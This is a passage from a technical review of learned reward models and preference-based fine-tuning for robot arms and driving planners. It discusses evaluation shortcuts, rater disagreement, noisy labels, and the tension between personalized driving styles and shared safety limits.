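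A tau of 0.64 means that about 82% of pairs are in the right order, if there are no ties. RoboReward's two models scored 0.50 and 0.47, and Robometer scored 0.55 when trained on RoboReward's data. The paper's text gives 0.66 for the main result and 976 test trajectories, but its tables give 0.64 and 571. By the table's count, 57% of the test trajectories come from a Franka arm, a very common robot in the training data, so the overall score is probably better evidence of performance in new rooms than on new robots.

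Scores also vary a lot between test sets. A version trained only on LIBERO reached 0.92 on simulated LIBERO tasks that were not in training, but the same noise procedure produced both the training and test failures. The full model scored 0.44 on RoboFAC, an outside collection of robot failures and corrections, and 0.80 after fine-tuning on that collection. Engineers who adopt such a model for a new setting will therefore probably need some data from that setting.

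### Training policies with these models

Policy training is the more demanding test of a reward model, because the policy can learn to exploit the model's errors. Liang and colleagues used each reward model to fine-tune a pretrained policy with reinforcement learning on a real robot arm. They measured each success rate over 20 trials.

| Task | Before | With RoboReward | With Robometer |
|---|---|---|---|
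| One stage | 20% | 55% | 85% |
| Two stages | 20% | 20% | 70% |

RoboReward often gave the highest score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the error. Lee and colleagues had trained their models against this mistake by changing instructions, and the models had ranked first and fourth among 22 on their own benchmark. The larger model improved real-robot learning more than Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 did, but less than rewards from people did. The wrong-object failures show that a model can do well on recorded videos and still give the wrong rewards to a policy that produces new ones.

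Robometer also helped on an SO-101 arm, which its training data doesn't include. Given a fixed mixture of expert and poor demonstrations of two tasks, a policy trained on its rewards succeeded on average 2.4 times as often as one trained with the best alternative. In simulation, policies trained from scratch learned two new LIBERO tasks two to four times as efficiently with the LIBERO-only reward model as with a plain success signal. This suggests that the model learned to do more than penalize jitter. But video models, like the reward models in Tien and colleagues' experiments, can miss what they cannot observe. Liang and colleagues give contact forces and grasp firmness as examples.

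### Testing for source shortcuts

Researchers usually test a reward model on a random tenth of the pairs, held out from training. The same cameras, rooms and policies then appear in both training and testing, so a shortcut based on any of them still works. Holding out a whole source is a stricter test. Robometer's test holds out entire laboratories, while RoboReward's benchmark uses held-out episodes from the same collections as its training data.

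A reward model that recognizes human control may also do well on data from a new laboratory, if people produce most of the successes there and learned policies most of the failures. Testing same-source pairs separately would expose this. Suppose 70% of the test pairs compare a person with a policy, and choosing the person is correct in 95% of them. A model that always chooses the person in these pairs and guesses on the rest would be right 81.5% of the time overall, but only 50% of the time on same-source pairs.

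The Robometer test partly addresses this problem because it ranks attempts at the same task, usually by the same robot in the same room. But its main results don't separate pairs by who or what controlled the robot. An even harder test would use only pairs that contradict the shortcut, such as a failed human attempt and a successful rollout. The videos could come from DROID's human failures and RoboArena's successful rollouts, since both use the same type of arm, but this test is a proposal and its value is unproven.

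Tien and colleagues used the most informative check with published results. Engineers train a policy on the learned reward, then compare the reward model's scores for that policy with its scores for trusted expert trajectories. If the policy scores higher than the experts but people judge it worse, the reward model is at fault. For a car, this check has to be run in a simulator. An easier first step would be to test the reward model on a planner version or car model held out of its training data. PAVE's recordings from five car models might allow this, but it appears that no one has tried such a test on a driving reward model.

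## When the demonstrators and raters themselves differ

A test that separates human from machine trajectories treats people as one source, although 50 people steered the arms for the DROID robot dataset alone. People differ in skill, in style, such as how long a gap they like to leave, and in values, such as how they weigh a passenger's time against a pedestrian's comfort. A recording often can't show which of these explains what a person did. A driver who brakes late may misjudge distances, enjoy driving that way, or think that pedestrians should wait. Engineers would want to correct the misjudgment, might offer the style as an option, and would have to decide whether to allow the disregard for pedestrians.

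Ignoring differences in style can produce a trajectory that nobody would choose. Take the parked truck from the earlier example, which half of all drivers pass on the left and half on the right. If they all keep 2 meters from its center and a network can output only one path, at sideways position $y$, its average squared error is

$$\tfrac12(y-2)^2+\tfrac12(y+2)^2=y^2+4$$

The error is smallest at $y=0$, where the car hits the truck. Always passing on the left would raise the error from 4 to 8.

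A generative model, which samples from many possible paths, can avoid the crash by sometimes going left and sometimes right, but the side is random, regardless of what the passenger prefers. Training on comparisons doesn't help if the raters are evenly split between left and right, because their labels cancel out and DPO leaves the odds of left versus right as they were in the reference policy.

### Separating the task from personal habits

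One remedy is to learn what people have in common separately from what is particular to each. Jayanthi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *DROID*, do this with recorded demonstrations only. (Their method has nothing to do with the robot dataset of the same name.) They split the reward for strategy $i$ into a shared part and a personal part:

$$R_i(s,a)=R_{\mathrm{task}}(s,a)+S_i(s,a)$$

They likewise split the value function, which determines the policy, into a common part and personal parts. A penalty on the size of the personal parts pushes whatever the demonstrators share into the common part.

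Suppose three drivers' rewards for waiting behind a cyclist are 4, 5 and 9. With equal amounts of data, the penalty alone is smallest when the shared reward is 5 and the personal parts are −1, 0 and 4. If the first driver supplied most of the data, the shared reward would be 4. So the "task" is whatever is most common in the data, which would include rolling through stop signs if every driver did it.

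Jayanthi and colleagues developed a method for modeling how human planners choose paths for NASA's Curiosity rover, using paths that 37 planners designed over 154 Martian days. They found significant differences between seven of the 666 pairs of planners, and five of those seven pairs included the same planner. With about four days per planner, the test could easily miss real differences. The differences it found may also reflect terrain rather than strategy, and the team acknowledges that both contribute. The method modeled the planners' paths 21% better than earlier methods, and its paths ended 90% closer to the destination.

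A simpler test shows why sharing helps. On a pole-balancing task with 20 artificial strategies and at most three demonstrations of each, the new method's trajectories were an average distance of 0.43 from the demonstrations. The distance was 0.93 for a single model trained on everything, which mixed the strategies together, and 1.29 for separate models of the same type, which had too little data. However, plain copying assigned a higher probability to the recorded actions than the new method did.

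The method requires the strategy behind each demonstration to be known in advance. It also doesn't model skill, so if a clumsy operator keeps missing a cup, it can treat the misses as intended and include them in that operator's personal reward. T-REX does use rankings to distinguish good attempts from bad ones, but it assumes a single order of quality for everyone.

### Thirty drivers in a simulator

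A more recent method infers a driver's style from a questionnaire. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Drive My Way*, asked 30 people about their background and driving habits, then had each of them drive 20 scenarios in the CARLA simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. One network turns the questionnaire of driver $m$ into a list of numbers $z_p^m$, called an embedding. Another turns a piece of that person's driving into an embedding $z_b^m$. Training minimizes

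$$-\log\frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(z_p^m,z_b^m)/\kappa\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(z_p^j,z_b^m)/\kappa\big)}$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ measures similarity and $\kappa$ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes between drivers. In effect, the networks learn to match each piece of driving to the right questionnaire. The car then needs only the questionnaire, so it can adapt to someone whose driving it has never recorded.

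The driving policy takes a driver's embedding as an input, and reinforcement learning rewards it for acting as that driver did. Yang and colleagues classify this as a preference method in their driving survey, though it trains on rewards rather than preference pairs.

Wang and colleagues also want the policy to behave differently for different drivers in the same scene, so they create extra examples by rescaling one driver's actions to resemble those of the least similar driver. The printed formula seems to be inverted. If a cautious driver's average throttle is 0.2 and a brisk driver's is 0.4, imitating the brisk driver should double the cautious driver's throttle, but the formula halves it. This is probably a misprint, since the trained policy drives faster for the brisker drivers.

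The main results cover four drivers, two of whom were not in the data for this training. The researchers clustered all the drivers by their recorded driving, then scored the policy by checking whether its rollouts for each person fell into that person's cluster. They did on 11 of 12 routes for each of the two drivers in the training data and on 10 of 12 for each of the two new ones. Another method, which adjusts its preferences for speed and comfort, succeeded on 3 to 7 routes per driver. Ten evaluators rated how similar the rollouts were to the drivers' own recordings, giving the policy 7.8 to 8.7 out of 10 and the other method 3.5 to 6.2.

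The paper says that the rollouts are recognizable as each driver's own style. Matching a rollout to a cluster is easier than matching it to one driver, because many drivers may share a cluster. Asking evaluators to pick out a driver's own recording from several would be a stricter test. Some of what the method learns as style may also be inexperience with a simulator, where people can't feel the car brake.

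### Tuning a planner to be more aggressive

TrajHF starts from a much larger body of real driving. Li, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe how the carmaker Li Auto built its preference data. (The same work also goes by the title *Learning Personalized Driving Styles via Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, under which its reward came up earlier.)

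Most driving reveals little about style, so the researchers first had to find scenes that do, such as overtaking a cyclist by using the opposite lane. Manual searching was too slow, but they found they could use takeovers to identify such scenes. They sorted the takeovers into six classes, including "too aggressive" and "too conservative", then derived rules or trained models from these classes to find similar scenes in the company's logs. Software then marks the key frame, where the driver begins to change speed or direction, and people check a random sample.

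The resulting dataset has 4,489 clips, all of aggressive driving. The method is meant for any style, but without a matching defensive set, the experiments can't show whether it can also make a planner more cautious. The training target is the recorded aggressive path, rather than anyone's comparison of two paths.

The planner is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and turns it into a path over several steps. For each scene it samples eight paths, and each gets a reward for closeness to the recorded path. Training compares each reward $r_k$ with those of the other samples:

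$$A_k=\frac{r_k-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}$$

Samples with a positive $A_k$ become more likely and the others less likely. A second loss trains the planner to keep producing its original paths, so that it keeps its ability to handle ordinary driving.

Five professional annotators then compared the tuned and original planners without knowing which was which. In the table, error is the average distance between the planner's samples and the recorded path.

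| Training | Error, aggressive scenes | Error, ordinary scenes | Variety of samples, aggressive scenes | Rated as good as the original or better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original planner | 1.49 | 1.04 | 0.36 | |
| Imitating aggressive paths | 1.25 | 1.23 | 0.39 | 65% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.12 | 0.91 | 0.26 | 75% |

The scores in the last column are less impressive than they look because ties count in the tuned planner's favor. A planner identical to the original would score 100%, and a score of 75% means that annotators found the original's level of aggression more suitable in a quarter of the comparisons. The researchers also chose the 199 test clips because the original planner had clearly missed the desired style in them.

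Oddly, training on aggressive paths also brought the planner closer to ordinary driving. This is probably partly because its samples became less varied, which removes stray paths and lowers the average error for any style. But the planner also learned something about the aggressive paths. With a stronger version of the second loss, the error in aggressive scenes still fell to 1.18 even though the variety stayed at 0.36.

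Li and colleagues also report a NAVSIM score of 94.0, well above the 91.3 of the best rival in their table. They got this score by choosing among 100 samples from a planner that they hadn't pretrained on Li Auto's data. The score seems to measure the planner's basic design, not its tuning to human preferences.

### When raters have different scores

Raters can disagree even when they watch the same well-driven car. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) assume several types of rater, each following a Bradley-Terry model with its own scores. As with the cautious and impatient raters earlier, a single set of scores generally can't reproduce the pooled answers.

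If a single policy has to serve everyone, engineers must combine the scores of the different types of rater. Shirali and colleagues show that the combination has to be a weighted sum. Adding ten points to every score of the cautious raters leaves their answers unchanged but could change which option is best for the worst-off type. The raters' answers therefore can't determine which option a rule that protects the worst-off type should choose, while a weighted sum ranks the options in the same order with or without the extra points. Shirali and colleagues give every person equal weight, so the goal is the highest average score.

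People given equal weight can still have unequal influence, because the Bradley-Terry model treats consistent choices as a sign of strong preference. Someone who picks the early stop 98% of the time has about four times the score gap of someone who picks it 73% of the time, even if the choice hardly matters to the more consistent person.

If both trajectories in each pair come from the same sampling distribution, pooled DPO ranks trajectories by their *Borda count*, the average win rate that IPO also uses, so its ranking can change with the sample. In one example with three options, raising the worst option's share of the sample from 2% to 4% changes which of the other two ranks first.

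Another of their examples concerns short, medium and long summaries, but the same numbers apply to following distances. The example has three equally common types of rater.

| Gap to the car ahead | Hurried raters' score | Cautious raters' score | Other raters' score | Average score | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 49.9% |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 50.2% |
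| Long | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 | 49.9% |

With $\beta=0.1$ and a reference policy that uses all three gaps equally often, the policy with the highest penalized average score keeps a medium gap 2% of the time, while pooled DPO keeps one 36% of the time. Shirali and colleagues call this "mediocrity promotion" because DPO favors an option that no type strongly likes.

A taxi company might still choose the medium gap, because the policy that does best on average alternates between tailgating and hanging back, and two thirds of passengers score each of those 0. A medium gap is also drivable, unlike the path between left and right. The stronger objection to pooled DPO is that the loss and the sampling produce this compromise without engineers choosing it.

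### What rater identities add

Suppose 80% of raters mildly favor a brisk stop over a gentle one and choose it 70% of the time. The other 20% strongly favor the gentle stop and choose the brisk one only 1% of the time. The brisk stop wins 56% of the pooled comparisons. But the average difference in score is $0.8\times0.85-0.2\times4.60=-0.24$, so the gentle stop has the higher average score.

Now suppose that all raters are alike and each chooses the brisk stop 56% of the time. The pooled answers are the same, but the brisk stop's average score is 0.25 higher. No amount of anonymous data can distinguish these two groups of raters. Shirali and colleagues prove that this problem is general, and that learning the ranking by average score requires some information about who gave each label.

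The least they ask for is pairs of labels from the same person. In the mixed group, one person asked twice chooses the brisk stop both times in 39% of cases, against 32% if all raters are alike. Such pairs make it possible to estimate $V$, the variance of the score gap across people. With $\bar\Delta$ for the average gap, the predicted share of votes becomes

$$P\approx\sigma(\bar\Delta)+\tfrac12\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,V$$

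where $\sigma''$ is the second derivative of the logistic function. Ordinary DPO leaves out the last term.

The correction can fail badly when disagreement is lopsided. For the brisk and gentle stops, it moves the estimated gap from 0.25 to 0.37, farther from the true −0.24, because a variance doesn't show that a small minority feels strongly. It also still wrongly ranks the medium following distance first. Multiplying the correction by more than about 2.4 would reverse that ranking, and Shirali and colleagues report that corrections stronger than their theory suggests worked better. But the same factor could reverse some correct rankings.

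With much more information, an exact answer is possible. If one rater of each type labels every pair, engineers can keep only the pairs on which all types agree. Multiplying the types' Bradley-Terry probabilities gives

$$P(A\succ B\mid\text{all agree})=\sigma\Big(\sum_u\big(r_u(A)-r_u(B)\big)\Big)$$

where $r_u$ is the score of type $u$. The sum is the average gap times the number of types, so a rescaled DPO loss can learn the right policy. The cost is high. If four types of rater all choose the early stop 70% of the time, they are unanimous on only 25% of pairs, and the rest go to waste.

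Shirali and colleagues prove that this waste of labels is unavoidable for a broad class of DPO-like losses when there are more than three types. Training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores instead takes more computation and storage but uses every label.

### Mistakes that look like disagreement

A label can also be a mistake, as when a tired rater clicks on the wrong video. It is right to ignore mistakes, but ignoring a dissenting rater removes a real preference. The two look the same in anonymous data. If 30% of labels favor passing on the right, either 30% of raters prefer the right or everyone prefers the left and clicks wrongly 30% of the time. Asking each rater the same question more than once helps here too, because dissenters usually repeat their choice while careless raters don't.

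In *RoDiF*, a method for tuning robots' diffusion policies, Vatsa, Xie and Jin (2026) assume that the minority labels are mistakes. The probability of a denoising process is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so DPO's log-ratio becomes a sum over those steps. Engineers set $\gamma$, an upper estimate of the share of wrong labels, and the policy's rankings need to match only a fraction $1-\gamma$ of the labels. With 100 labels and $\gamma=0.3$, 30 can go unmatched.

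In practice, each vote is a smooth function, $\sigma(x)$, of the policy's score gap $x$ for the pair, which limits the influence of labels that the policy strongly contradicts. At $x=-5$, the slope of the vote is under 0.01, while the slope of DPO's loss is 0.99, close to its maximum. The labels that fit the policy worst therefore influence DPO the most, even though they may be wrong.

Vatsa and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks with 0%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the labels deliberately reversed. For every rate except 40%, the table shows how often the robot did the task in the preferred way.

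| Task and preferred behavior | Before tuning | No reversed labels | 20% reversed | 30% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid obstacles, passing on the left | 20% | 88% | 86% | 84% |
| Push blocks to matching targets | 20% | 68% | 75% | 66% |
| Sort blocks, red first | 23% | 38% | 34% | 33% |
| Align a box by pushing from inside | 82% | 90% | 89% | 86% |
| Stack blocks in a set order | 26% | 52% | 43% | 41% |

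They report that plain DPO did about as well with clean labels, but its performance dropped more as the share of reversed labels grew, up to the highest rate they tested. On the obstacle task with 20% of labels reversed, a policy trained with SimPO, the loss TakeAD uses, passed on the left only 9% of the time.

These results are encouraging for random errors, but real errors are probably harder to handle. The researchers collected trajectories showing the preferred and rejected behavior, paired every preferred one with every rejected one, and reversed pairs at random. Each preferred trajectory therefore still won most of its comparisons. A rater who misunderstands the instructions would reverse all of her labels, which might all be for the same kind of scene. The researchers also knew the error rate, and for two of the tasks they adjusted $\gamma$ to match it. With real raters, someone would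 have to estimate that rate.

The obstacle task also shows the danger of assuming that minority labels are errors. The robot learned to pass on the left 84% of the time, although 30% of the labels favored the right. If those labels had come from people who really preferred passing on the right, the method would have suppressed their preference just as much.

### Personal style and a common safety standard

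There is a good case for a car that drives the way its passengers like. Li Auto's drivers sometimes took over because the car was too conservative, and taking over can be dangerous if the driver misjudges the situation. A car tuned to the average passenger may also suit very few people.

The case for a common standard is that other people share the risk. A pedestrian at a crossing can't choose the approaching car's settings, and she has to predict what it will do without knowing who is inside. Shirali and colleagues, who study varied preferences, also name safety as an area where a single policy for everyone may be better.

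In *Drive My Way*, the car uses a driver's profile and accepts spoken-style instructions such as "I'm in a rush". A language model turns each instruction into weights for safety, efficiency and comfort and a minimum time to collision, and experts review the values. Aggressive instructions lower that minimum, so personal settings can reduce the safety margin.

With flexible weights, the car completed 67.4% of its simulated routes under aggressive instructions, compared with 71.6% under conservative ones. A version with fixed weights completed 71.0% under aggressive instructions and drove slightly faster on average (7.9 meters per second against 7.7). The flexible weights improved a separate efficiency score, but it isn't clear that a hurried passenger would arrive any sooner.

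How much aggressive instructions lower the driving score also depends on the driver. In emergency-braking scenes, they lowered it from 95.1 to 84.0 for one of the brisk drivers, but by no more than two points for the other three. A driving style and an instruction may be unsafe together even if each is acceptable alone.

One compromise is to fix the limits that protect other people and let passengers choose within them. This works well for how gently a car brakes at a red light, but it's harder for following distance, which affects comfort, travel time and safety. Setting limits for everyone also requires a value judgment. For example, the WOD-E2E rubric deducts twice as much for a safety problem as for unnecessary braking, and another team could reasonably choose a different ratio.

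Wang and colleagues could measure the downside of such a compromise by keeping the minimum time to collision the same for every instruction and changing only the other settings. Their fixed-weight version instead holds the weights constant but still lets the safety threshold vary with the passenger's instruction.
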